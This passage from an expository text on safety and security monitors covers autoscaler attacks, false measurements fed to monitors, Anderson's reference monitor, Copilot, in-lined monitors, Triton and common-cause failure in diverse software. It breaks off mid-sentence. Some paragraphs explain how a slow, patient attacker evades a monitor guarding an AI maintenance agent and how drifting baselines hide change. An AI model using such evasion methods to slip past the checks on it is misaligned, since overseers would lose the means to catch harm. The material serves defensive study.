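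This can happen without an attacker. Kubernetes, a system for running containers, has an autoscaler that adds or removes copies of a program, by default based on processor and memory use. *Automatic Adjustment of HPA Parameters and Attack Prevention in Kubernetes* (2026) points out that both can look normal when a program has crashed or a service it depends on is failing, while users receive error messages. The autoscaler then does not act. Because an error message usually takes less processing than a real page, processor use may even fall, and the autoscaler may respond by removing copies that still work.

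An attacker can also send a flood of worthless requests, which use real processor time, so the autoscaler adds copies and the owner pays for them. The measurements are correct, but the autoscaler mistakenly treats all the requests as demand. The same paper proposes to distinguish attack traffic from normal traffic and to cut the maximum number of copies to one when an attack starts. That limits the bill, but anyone who could make ordinary traffic look like an attack could shrink a busy site to a single copy. *SPARK* (2026) combines an autoscaler that predicts demand with small programs that inspect network traffic at a low level and pass on warnings, so that the site grows only for legitimate traffic. These programs give the loop measurements that don't come from the application itself.

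Researchers were slow to study such attacks. In the 96 papers that Weyns and colleagues reviewed, security, availability, accuracy and usability together made up only 12% of the concerns that self-adaptation was supposed to affect. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review on security and safety of self-adaptive systems*, searched for work on attacks and hazards and selected 21 papers. They found that the analyses often made naive assumptions and so left out the adaptation process, and that most authors tested their proposals in simulations of simple cases.

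*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) addresses false measurements more directly. It concerns mobile phone networks in which a learned controller runs under a monitor. The usual safety guarantees assume that the monitor has the true state of the system, or an estimate with a limited random error. But the monitor relies on reports from phones, and an attacker can easily own phones. Even without forging a report, the attacker can deliberately cause a poor signal at a phone, which then reports it truthfully and passes every cryptographic check. Similarly, if someone packed ice around the probe in the hot-water tank, the water would boil even though the probe measured its own temperature correctly and its signal arrived unaltered.

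A monitor can partly defend itself by checking whether a series of measurements makes sense. *ConfGuard* (2026) tests this on an AI agent that arranges engine maintenance using predictions of each engine's remaining working life. An attacker altered the sensor data of 100 test engines to make healthy ones seem worn out. A check that only required each prediction to lie in the possible range caught nothing. A stricter check also limited how far a prediction could move from one time window to the next. Against the cruder attacks, the stricter check detected the tampering on every engine before any harmful action, and in one of those attacks it cut the attacker's success rate in causing false alarms from 100% to 14%.

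The stricter check did much worse against a patient attacker who kept every change within the limit. It did not catch the attack in time on any engine, and the attacker caused false alarms in 64% of the time windows when the engine was healthy. The limit still helped somewhat, because it forced the attacker to spread the change over several windows, which left a steady downward trend in the records that a longer-term check might find. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a related weakness in monitors that keep re-estimating what is normal from recent data, because a change that is slow enough becomes part of the norm.

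Moving the managing system to a safer machine would not have stopped any of these attacks, because the move protects the loop's code but not its inputs.

### When the manager's computer fails

If the news site saves money by running its managing system on one of its three servers, it becomes vulnerable to a common-cause failure. When that server fails, the site loses both a third of its capacity and the only component that could have ordered a replacement.

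Running the managing system on a separate machine avoids this, but that machine can still fail. The three servers then keep running with their last configuration. Nobody notices while traffic is low, but the site collapses when the next big story brings a surge of readers.

Weyns requires a managing system to have fail-safe modes. For example, if the loop cannot find a suitable configuration in the time available, it can switch the managed system to a reduced service or ask a person what to do. This does not help if the loop has stopped, because the loop itself must make the switch or ask the person.

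*On Interacting Control Loops in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Vromant, Weyns and colleagues, 2011) describes how to handle a failure that stops both a manager and the system it manages. The example system consists of cameras along a motorway, each with its own computer and a limited view, with no control centre. When a traffic jam extends across several views, the cameras concerned form a group, and one of them becomes the master and coordinates the rest. Each camera's computer also runs a manager that repairs the system after failures. Since this manager cannot report the failure of its own computer, the managers check on one another. Each regularly sends a message to the cameras on which its own camera depends, and treats a missing reply as a failure.

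In one scenario, a jam covers cameras 2, 3 and 4, with camera 2 as master, and camera 1 forms a group of its own next to them. When camera 2 goes silent, the repair has five stages:

1. The managers on cameras 1, 3 and 4 detect the missing replies.
2. They stop their cameras from communicating with camera 2.
3. Cameras 3 and 4 elect a new master, in this case camera 3.
4. Camera 3 collects the local traffic data from its group.
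5. Camera 3 tells camera 4 and the neighbouring master, camera 1, to resume normal communication.

The system then works again, except that no camera covers the stretch of road in front of camera 2.

A simple MAPE loop makes a single pass from monitoring to execution, so it needs a complete plan before the first change. It was not enough for this repair, because the later stages depend on who wins the election. Vromant and colleagues therefore let one loop plan and execute several times after a single analysis. They also let loops on different cameras exchange messages during each step, because no manager can hold an election alone.

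Each manager in this design shares a computer with the camera it manages, so by that measure the separation is poor. The repair is possible because the managers on cameras 1, 3 and 4 share no computer with camera 2. But the design handles only silent failures, in which a broken camera stops responding and sends no incorrect data. A camera under an intruder's control could keep answering the regular messages while reporting clear roads, so it would stay in the group and might even win an election.

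### Replicating and managing the managers

Weyns and Andersson describe three ways to arrange the loops in a system with no central control. In the simplest, each loop manages its own part and exchanges nothing with the others, so one loop's changes can disrupt another's part without warning. In the second, the loops also collect data from neighbouring parts, and in the third, they coordinate their adaptations. Better information reduces these side effects but makes the parts more dependent on one another. This dependence is a security risk, because a compromised part can do damage through the same messages that help its neighbours.

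Yuan and Malek found few self-protecting systems without a central controller. One exception was MAFTIA, whose local controllers communicate directly. Another project, SCIT, has a central controller but relies less on detection. It rotates a set of redundant servers and periodically restores each one to a clean state whether or not anything seems wrong, so a server's false report that it is healthy does not cancel its next cleaning. This limits how long an intrusion lasts but does not prevent another, because the restored server may still have the weakness that let the intruder in.

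IBM's design offers a hierarchy instead. An autonomic manager has its own sensors and effectors, so a second manager can observe and adjust it, and an orchestrating manager can manage a whole set. On the news site, a second manager could detect that the first had produced no measurements for a minute and restart it on another machine. Weyns allows any number of layers, each managing the one below, but reports that most systems have just one and that designers rarely add more than two. However many layers there are, the top one has no manager. In Weyns's examples, the upper layers look for long-term patterns and adjust the strategy of the layer below, rather than check whether that layer still works.

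### Two cloud outages

People often do part of the managing system's work. Mahdavi Hezavehi distinguishes a human in the loop, who carries out some of the managing system's functions, from a human on the loop, who observes the system and acts only when necessary. Both need reliable information about the system. In two large cloud outages, the provider's public status page, which customers rely on for that information, failed along with the service.

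Amazon's service health dashboard evidently depended on S3, the storage service whose health it was supposed to display, during an outage on 28 February 2017. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2017) explains that the S3 team was investigating a slow billing system when, at 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, a team member entered one input to a command incorrectly and removed more servers than intended. S3 stores data for thousands of websites, and the interruption, which lasted about four hours, affected Slack, Trello and the website of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, among others. IBTimes UK reported that Amazon could not update the dashboard for the first few hours. According to eWeek's *AWS Outage Shows Even the Most Reliable Cloud Platforms Crash*, the company promised updates on Twitter, and the dashboard began to show conditions accurately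 once S3 was running again.

The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, a component that checks quotas, the limits on how much customers may use. According to Google's account, quoted in Willison (2025), Google had added code for a new kind of quota check on 29 May. The code lacked appropriate error handling, and it had never run during the gradual release because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. Two weeks later someone made such a policy change, and Service Control crashed. According to Google's incident report, reposted on the status page of the software company Ventrata, the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. It was delayed because the outage had also taken down the infrastructure of Cloud Service Health, Google's status page. Full recovery took up to 2 hours and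 40 minutes in the slowest region, where Google had to restart Service Control gradually to protect the systems it depends on.

Neither status page caused the outage it failed to report, but customers had to work out for themselves whether the fault was their own or the provider's. A page that shows "normal" until someone changes it is especially misleading in this situation. The traffic cameras use the opposite rule, under which a missing signal counts as a failure. A status page that applied this rule to a regular signal from the service, and ran on another company's servers, could have shown a warning within minutes.

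## Protecting a monitor from tampering

An attacker who can rewrite a monitor doesn't need to feed it false measurements. The US Air Force faced this problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this safely. Older machines had served one user at a time, so operators could run a secret job by itself. On a time-sharing machine, several users' programs were in memory together, and only the operating system kept them apart.

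Many of these users wrote their own programs. The panel worried most about a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account whose program alters the operating system and switches off its controls. Manufacturers had designed those controls to contain accidents, and the controls did this fairly well. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) reports an informal view among security staff that shared computers disclosed secrets by accident less often than people handling paper did. But every known "tiger team", a group that tests a system by deliberately trying to break in, had succeeded. Anderson adds that a failed attempt would not have shown that a system was secure, because the team might have missed a flaw.

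### Three requirements for a reference monitor

Anderson's solution is a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. It compares the attempt with a table of permissions that has a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. A clerk's row might allow reading the parts catalogue and forbid any use of the flight plans. The monitor has to meet three requirements:

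- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs at every access.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A monitor that meets any two of these requirements can still be useless. Suppose it has only 500 instructions, engineers have verified them all, and it runs at every access, but its table of permissions sits in memory that the clerk's program can write to. The clerk adds "read" to the entry for the flight plans. At the next access, the monitor runs as the engineers intended, finds the permission and allows the read. Anderson saw a similar danger in the Burroughs 6700 computer, which left some of the data that defined a program's access rights accessible to users' programs.

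Now suppose the clerk cannot tamper with the monitor or its table, but the printing service bypasses the check because it has to read everyone's files. When the clerk asks for a printout of the flight plans, the monitor never runs, even though it is intact and correct.

Finally, suppose the monitor is in protected memory and has no known bypass, but has 250,000 instructions. One of them mishandles very long file names, and the clerk can use this mistake to write into the monitor's memory. The designers believed that nobody could tamper with the monitor, but they had no way to test so much code completely.

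GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, failed on all three counts. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or print anything, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran without this restriction. GCOS III was also unsuitable as the monitor itself, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse and testers had already broken into it several times.

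### Privilege levels and the security kernel

The processors of the time already had a basic form of protection, which modern processors still use. The processor runs in either a user state or a supervisor state. In the user state, it does not carry out instructions that change the limits on memory or operate devices directly. To access a file, a program executes a special instruction that switches the processor to the supervisor state and starts the operating system at a point the program cannot choose. The program therefore cannot write to the monitor's memory, and it can reach the file only through code where designers can put a check.

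This arrangement protects the operating system from users, but nothing protects it from mistakes in its own code. Code in the supervisor state can use all of the memory, so a mistake anywhere in it can give an attacker the same access. Many of the system's services also could not identify which program had called them, so they had no basis for refusing a request.

Anderson proposed a security kernel, a small part of the operating system that contains the reference monitor's software and the related access controls. Most other services lose their special privileges and run with the permissions of the user they are serving. When the printing service works for a clerk, for example, it can open only the clerk's files, so a request for someone else's flight plans fails even if the service is full of bugs. Engineers therefore need to verify only the kernel.

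The panel also considered a kernel that divides the hardware into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. This isolates users well, but Anderson thought it might restrict the sharing of data and programs too much for some purposes.

### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base consists of all the components whose failure could break the system's security. It includes the kernel and everything beneath it. The processor is part of the base because it carries out the kernel's checks. Even if a check is written correctly, a faulty processor could treat "refuse" as "allow" and let a clerk read flight plans that the check should have withheld. The memory hardware is included because it keeps users' programs away from the kernel's data, and the firmware that starts the machine is included because it could load a different kernel.

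*Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* (Lampson, 1990) describes a stack of systems in which a computer implements an operating system, which implements a database system, which implements a user's query. Trusting any of these systems may require verifying that the one beneath implements it correctly. It does not require verifying the systems above, since a well-designed operating system kernel stays secure however badly a query behaves.

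Some parts of the trusted computing base are not on the machine. A compiler, which translates the kernel's source code into instructions, could insert a hidden way in. Anderson wanted engineers either to certify that such tools were free of these "trap doors" or to check their output independently. The reference monitor also depends on users being identified correctly. If a clerk logs in with a general's password, even a monitor that works correctly will give the clerk the general's permissions.

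Kernels grew over time. Schneider, Morrisett and Harper's *A Language-Based Approach to Security* notes that the source code of Windows 2000 ran to millions of lines. Its designers had put much of the graphics software into the kernel's memory, because switching between separate areas of memory slows a computer down. The rules that kernels enforced were also too coarse to stop some attacks. The Love Bug virus arrived as a script in an email. When the recipient opened the message, the mail program ran the script with all of the recipient's permissions, without involving the kernel. The script could therefore read the address book and send itself to everyone in it.

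### Copilot, a monitor on a separate card

If an attacker takes over the kernel, no monitor that depends on the kernel is reliable. Intruders often install a rootkit, a set of programs that hides their presence and helps them return. More advanced rootkits alter the kernel so that, for example, a list of running programs omits the intruder's. A detection tool on the same machine gets its information through the same kernel, so it can receive the same false list. *Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) describes a race in which each new detection tool prompts the writers of rootkits to find better ways to hide.

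Their own monitor, Copilot, runs on a plug-in card with its own processor. The card reads the computer's memory directly, without help from the kernel, and works like this:

1. While the administrator believes the kernel is clean, the card computes hashes of the kernel's instructions, of any add-on modules and of some critical tables. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes when the data changes.
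2. Every 30 seconds, the card computes the hashes again and compares them with the originals.
3. If they differ, the card sends a report over its own cable to the administrator's laptop, and the administrator judges whether the change was legitimate.

Petroni and colleagues tested Copilot on 12 publicly available Linux rootkits, and it detected each one within 30 seconds of installation. Eleven entered the kernel as add-on modules. The other, SucKIT, wrote itself directly into the kernel's memory and did not appear in the list of modules. Copilot slowed the host only slightly as long as the checks were not too frequent. A web server lost 0.84% of its throughput with a check every 30 seconds, but 13.5% with continuous checks.

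The separate cable matters as much as the separate processor. A cheaper design would send cryptographically protected messages through the monitored computer. An intruder could not forge these messages but could easily block them, and the administrator would know only that they had stopped. The cable also lets the laptop check regularly that the card is still working. These checks reveal an intruder who has cut the card's power by switching off the computer, or who keeps resetting the card.

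Copilot is very hard to tamper with from the computer it monitors, but it is not a reference monitor, because it does not run at every access. An intruder who alters the kernel and restores it between two checks might escape notice, although checking at irregular intervals would make this harder to time. Copilot also cannot stop a rootkit from running before the next check. If the kernel was already compromised when Copilot computed the original hashes, it will treat that kernel as correct.

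Other designs put the monitor in software beneath the operating system (virtual-machine introspection) or in a special mode of the main processor. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues object in *A Coprocessor-Based Introspection Framework Via Intel Management Engine* that these designs either need a large trusted computing base or take processor time from the operating system. Their monitor uses the Management Engine, a separate Intel processor.

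A monitor on another processor may have trouble interpreting the data in memory. Chevalier, Plaquin and colleagues (2018) address this by inserting code into the monitored firmware. The code reports the firmware's behaviour to an isolated processor, which evaluates it. An attacker cannot reach the isolated processor, but the reporting code is still inside the firmware it reports on.

### Checks inside the program they restrain

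In *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies*, Erlingsson and Schneider (1999) put the entire monitor inside the program it restrains. This seems to make tampering easier, but they wanted to avoid two problems with keeping the monitor in separate memory. Switching to a separate monitor takes time, and it has to happen at every relevant step. A separate monitor is also easy to invoke only when the program calls the operating system. A rule about how a web browser's helper programs may use the browser's own resources might involve no such calls, so the monitor would never be invoked to apply it.

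A tool called a rewriter creates an in-lined reference monitor by adding checks to a finished program before anyone runs it. One of Schneider's examples of an enforceable policy is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. To enforce this policy, the rewriter adds a variable that starts at 0. Before every instruction that reads a file, it inserts code that sets the variable to 1. Before every instruction that sends a message, it inserts a test that halts the program if the variable is 1.

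A hostile program might try to set the variable back to 0, jump past the test, or change its own code while running. It might also load new code that contains no tests. The rewriter has to rule out all of these, either by analysing the program or by modifying it further.

Erlingsson and Schneider's version for Intel processors does this by adding a second rule to every program. The program may write only to its own data, and may jump only to places that the compiler has listed as legitimate destinations. None of these lies between a check and the instruction it guards. The rewriter enforces the second rule in the same way as the first, with a check before each write or jump. This looks circular, because these checks also sit inside the program, but a short proof by contradiction shows that it works:

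1. Only a write or some kind of jump (including calls and returns) can disable the checks.
2. Suppose the program manages to do so, and consider the first instruction that succeeds.
3. The rewriter put a check immediately before that instruction. Since no earlier instruction disabled anything, the check is intact and has just run.
4. The check halts the program before a forbidden write or jump, so the instruction never runs. This contradicts the assumption that it succeeded.

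The proof relies on the fact that programs compiled by gcc do not modify their own code and jump only to listed places. A program written by hand to defeat the checks might not have these properties. The version for Java relies instead on the language's type rules, which a fairly simple program can check without trusting the compiler. These rules stop the original program from naming the added variables or jumping into the middle of the added code. The rewriter still has to forbid reflection and the loading of new code during a run, because a program that can inspect and alter itself might find the monitor.

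On the Intel version, with only the memory rule in force, the checks made a program that calculates message fingerprints take 1.36 times as long to run, and one that uses memory heavily take 3.64 times as long. With the Java version, Erlingsson and Schneider rebuilt the checks of Java's own security manager and measured no significant difference in overhead. They nevertheless thought neither prototype could become a practical tool, partly because their language for writing policies was awkward. Intel machine code also has no explicit notion of a function, so enforcing even a rule about function calls requires first identifying which instructions make up a call.

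In-lining keeps the trusted computing base fairly small. The base still includes the rewriter and the software that translates the policy, which together came to about 5,000 lines for the Intel version. A more sophisticated rewriter could remove more unnecessary checks and make programs faster, but a mistake in it might remove a necessary check. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the rewriter should also produce a proof that its output obeys the policy. A small, separate checker could then verify the proof, and only the checker would have to be trustworthy. One existing proof checker is about six pages of code.

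Making sure that the checks catch every relevant event is also not trivial in modern object-oriented languages, as Vanoverberghe and Piessens point out in *A Caller-Side Inline Reference Monitor for an Object-Oriented Intermediate Language*. In these languages, the code that a call reaches may be determined only when the program runs, so the rewriter cannot always find the relevant calls by looking for a name.

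A monitor can share a program and memory with the code it restrains and still resist tampering, as in-lined monitors do. Hostile code can defeat a monitor if it can write to the monitor or act without passing the monitor's check. Running the monitor in separate memory or on a separate processor can prevent this, as can rewriting the code.

The monitor's location still matters for other dangers. An in-lined check, like the temperature rule inside the tank controller's own program, never runs if the processor freezes first. It also does not protect against an intruder who can install new firmware without sending it through the rewriter.

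### Triton, an attack on a separate safety system

In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to compromise a petrochemical plant's safety system. Unlike an in-lined monitor, the safety system had its own controllers, separate from the plant's ordinary ones. This separation would have been good protection if the ordinary controllers had broken down, but engineers sometimes have to reprogram a safety controller, and the attackers gained the means to do so.

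US prosecutors allege that the intruders used stolen credentials and a server that stored the plant's operating records to reach an engineering workstation, according to Dark Reading's *Indictment Against Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*. The workstation belonged to the ordinary control system but was also connected to the safety system.

The malware then altered the firmware in the safety controllers' memory, according to CISA, FBI, and DOE's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022). The change let the attackers read and modify that memory and run their own code. The safety program that a plant's engineers write runs on this firmware, so the firmware is part of the program's trusted computing base. The program could have failed to shut down the plant even if the attackers had left it unchanged.

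The safety system was not tamper-proof in Anderson's sense, although its controllers had some protection. Each had a physical key switch, and ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018) states that the malware could deploy its payload only when the switch was in the "program" position, where someone had evidently left it. The same advisory lists two flaws in how the controllers handled memory, one of which could give an attacker supervisor-level access.

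Bugs in the malware caused the plant to shut down, and investigators found the intrusion while looking into the shutdown. The plant stayed shut for several days. In its analysis *HatMan*, the American agency ICS-CERT called the ability to compromise a safety system nearly unprecedented and warned that the malware's creators might well have fixed the bugs since.

Much of the official advice is about controlling who can write to the safety system. ICS-CERT passes on the manufacturer's recommendations to keep the controllers in locked cabinets, never to leave the key in the "program" position, and to show operators an alarm whenever the key is in that position. The FBI also recommends a one-way gateway for any application that needs data from the safety system. The control room can then display the system's readings, but an intruder in the control room's network cannot use that link to send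 anything back.

A safety controller that nobody could reprogram would be immune to this kind of attack, but its flaws could never be fixed. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, released a corrected version in June 2018. Almost four years later, the FBI warned that older versions were still in use and vulnerable.

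## Why separate components still fail together

Two protective components can fail together even if they share no parts and nobody attacks them. How often this happens determines how much protection the second component adds. Suppose the hot-water tank has two cut-offs, either of which can disconnect the heater, and each fails one in every 1,000 times the water overheats. Engineers call each cut-off a channel and each overheating a demand, so each channel has a probability of failure on demand of 0.001. Multiplying the two probabilities gives one joint failure in a million demands, but this is correct only if the channels fail independently.

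That is correct only if the failures are statistically independent, meaning that the failure of one channel does not change the probability that the other fails. In symbols, P(B fails | A fails) = P(B fails), or equivalently P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails). Putting the channels in separate boxes does not guarantee this. If both cut-offs are in the same damp cupboard and one has corroded, the other probably has too.

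When damp corrodes and disables both cut-offs, the result is a common-cause failure. The shared cause can also be a part that both use, a technician who makes the same mistake on both, or a misunderstanding shared by two design teams.

### The beta factor

Safety engineers often allow for common causes with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fixed fraction β of each channel's failures also disables the other channel, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each channel has a probability *p* of failure on demand, then

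P(both fail) ≈ β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* = 0.001 and β = 5%, the first term is 0.00005 and the second is 0.0000009. Both cut-offs then fail together about once in 20,000 demands, roughly 50 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and nearly all of these double failures have a common cause. A third cut-off barely helps if the common cause disables all three. Making each cut-off ten times as reliable reduces double failures by a factor of about 10, compared with 100 if failures were independent.

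The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, includes a method for estimating β. Designers score points for measures such as running the two channels' cables along separate routes, using different technologies and training maintenance staff. For a pair of channels, the score gives a β between 0.5% and 10%.

This method is for hardware faults. If both channels run the same program, a programming mistake will affect both on the same input, however far apart the computers are, so β is effectively 100% for such mistakes.

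### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The obvious remedy is to have different people write the programs. In N-version programming, *N* teams work separately from the same specification, their programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) lists railway signalling, Airbus flight controls and reactor protection among the applications of diverse software. Some advocates hoped that voting would make up for less careful development. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson) cites a suggestion that hobbyists could supply the programs by mail order.

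Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program takes up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether the points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a reference program.

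Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of these. Independent failures would have produced about 127 inputs with multiple failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The difference is about 100 standard deviations, where 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

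Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always at limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of 0° but forgot that 180° also means a straight line. This fault made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault occurred at both universities, so shared teachers do not explain why the students made the same mistakes.

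### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote and answer the critics' objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics pointed to a later experiment at UCLA with six flight-control programs, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson replied that this experiment counted faults but never tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a low count of identical faults does not show that the programs fail independently. A NASA-led study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, tested for independence and also rejected it.

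The critics also complained that the development process was casual, the programmers were students and the programs were tested too little, but the UCLA experiments used students too. The 27 programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although Knight and Leveson concede that the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.

Another objection was that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, since its specification was 6 pages long, compared with 64 for the flight-control programs. Knight and Leveson answer that the longer specification left less room for diversity because it prescribed algorithms as well as requirements.

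Knight and Leveson's reply is convincing on the main point, since their critics had no experiment that tested for independence and found it. It is less clear how far the result extends to other programs, as Knight and Leveson had already said.

Bishop gives a reason why the anti-missile problem may have been close to a worst case. The problem's logic combines many conditions with OR, which can hide errors. If a program gets one condition wrong, the result changes only when all the other conditions are false. Suppose the other conditions are all false for a fraction *q* of inputs, and two programs make errors in their conditions independently, at rates *a* and *b*. The programs then visibly fail at rates *aq* and *bq*, and both fail together at rate *abq*. If these failures were independent, they would coincide at rate *aq* × *bq*. The programs therefore fail together 1/*q* times as often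 as independent failures would, or ten times as often if *q* is 0.1, even though their mistakes are unrelated.

Voting can be worthwhile even when failures are not independent. In the experiment with 27 programs, groups of three had an average failure rate of 0.004%, compared with 0.07% for a single program. The benefit was smaller in the NASA study, where the average group of three failed a quarter as often as a single program, according to Bishop.

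Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. The agents wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the acceptance test. Two or more of these failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, the same one the students had used, though Knight and Leveson had thought that none of the students' shared faults came from ambiguity.

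### Hard demands

People who work separately can make the same mistakes because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee modelled this mathematically in 1985, and Littlewood and Miller generalised the model in 1989. Littlewood and Rushby give the central result in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012).

For each possible demand *x*, let θ_A(*x*) be the probability that a program fails on *x* if a team like A's develops it, and define θ_B(*x*) in the same way. Averaging each function over all demands gives the channels' overall probabilities of failure, *p*_A and *p*_B. If the teams work separately, the probability that both programs fail on a particular demand is θ_A(*x*) × θ_B(*x*). Averaging this product over all demands gives

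P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive when demands that are hard for one team also tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each channel fails on 10% of the hard demands and on no others. Each channel then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all demands, or once in 1,000. Both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of all demands, or once in 10,000. That is 100 times as often as the once in a million expected if the channels failed independently across all demands. The covariance accounts for 0.000099 of the 0.0001. If channel A fails, the demand must be hard, so the probability that channel B also fails is 10% instead of 0.1%.

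If no demand is hard for both channels, they never fail together, which is better than independence. Bishop describes an experiment on reactor-protection programs in which some pairs of faults behaved this way. One fault always made its program give a wrong 1 and the other always made its program give a wrong 0, so at least one program was right every time.

Engineers can try to make the hard demands differ between channels by giving each channel a different task. In a nuclear plant, for example, one channel might monitor temperature and another pressure. This also offers some protection against a mistake in the specification, which all the versions share in N-version programming.

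The model explains why joint failures are common, but people can rarely use it to calculate the probability of one in a real system, because they typically do not know the covariance.

### A complex channel backed by a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking whether one of the channels might have no faults. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Either of the station's two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, and its probability of failure on demand was required to be no more than 0.001. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and does not depend on software. It is so simple that its design might have no faults.

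Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. This is stricter than meeting a specification, because the specification may be wrong. Nobody can be certain that a channel is perfect, but an assessor can estimate the probability that it is not. Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. The argument then goes as follows:

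1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect channel never fails, so if both fail, A has failed and B is imperfect.
3. The probability that the system fails is therefore no greater than the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B's imperfection is a fact about its whole design and does not vary from one demand to the next. If we already know *p*_A and *p*_B, learning that B is imperfect tells us nothing more about whether A will fail on this demand. We can therefore multiply the two probabilities.

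The result is

P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B

If the complex channel has a 0.001 probability of failing on a demand, as at Sizewell B, and the simple channel has a 0.01 probability of being imperfect, the probability that the system fails on a demand is at most 1 in 100,000. The 0.01 is Littlewood and Rushby's illustration, not a figure for the plant.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid here because a hard demand makes B more likely to fail on that demand, but not more likely to have a design flaw. However, the bound assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. In the earlier example with hard demands, B certainly has faults, so *p*_B is 1 and the bound is 0.001. The true figure is 0.0001, so the bound is correct but ten times too high.

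The argument also requires that each channel be able to make the system safe on its own, and that the two share almost no machinery. The claim of perfection has to cover everything in B's design, including its sensors. A single failure in B's final testing invalidates the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the channel entirely. For simplicity, they leave out random hardware breakdowns, which are easier to estimate and add to the analysis.

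### When one doubt affects both estimates

In practice, assessors do not know *p*_A and *p*_B, and their beliefs about the two may be linked. For example, if channel A fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood what safety requires, which would make them doubt channel B as well.

Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the developers understood the requirements well or badly. If they understood them well, *p*_A is 0.0001 and *p*_B is 0.001. If they understood them badly, *p*_A is 0.0019 and *p*_B is 0.019. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, as before, and their product is 0.00001. But the average of the two products is about 0.000018, so multiplying the averages understates the risk by almost half.

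Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into a separate number *C*, the probability that something common to both channels makes the system certain to fail. If *P*_A and *P*_B are the assessor's average estimates when there is no such common problem, the total is at most *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*_A × *P*_B. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 0.00001 for *C*, which matches a recommended lower limit in British nuclear practice for claimed probabilities of common-cause failure. With the earlier figures, the total is about 0.00002.

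Half of this total comes from *C*, so improving the channels has a limited effect. In *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby uses 0.001 instead of 0.01 for the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. This tenfold stronger claim lowers the total only to 0.000011. No improvement to either channel can bring the total below 0.00001, the value of *C*.

Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a way to avoid assumptions about how the beliefs are linked. If an assessor is 95% confident that *p*_A is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that *p*_B is below 0.0001, the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's probability of failure is below 0.00000001. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The rule gives a level of confidence in a bound, but not an overall probability of failure.

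Perfection is also hard to establish by testing, because a channel that has passed every test might be perfect or might fail extremely rarely. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) reports that under the most cautious assumptions, even an infinite number of successful tests need not increase confidence in perfection.

They therefore propose a weaker claim. A channel is quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is below some small number ε. If a reactor has about two demands a year for 50 years, an ε of 0.0001 gives a 99% chance that the channel never fails in the reactor's lifetime. With *p*_B now standing for the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

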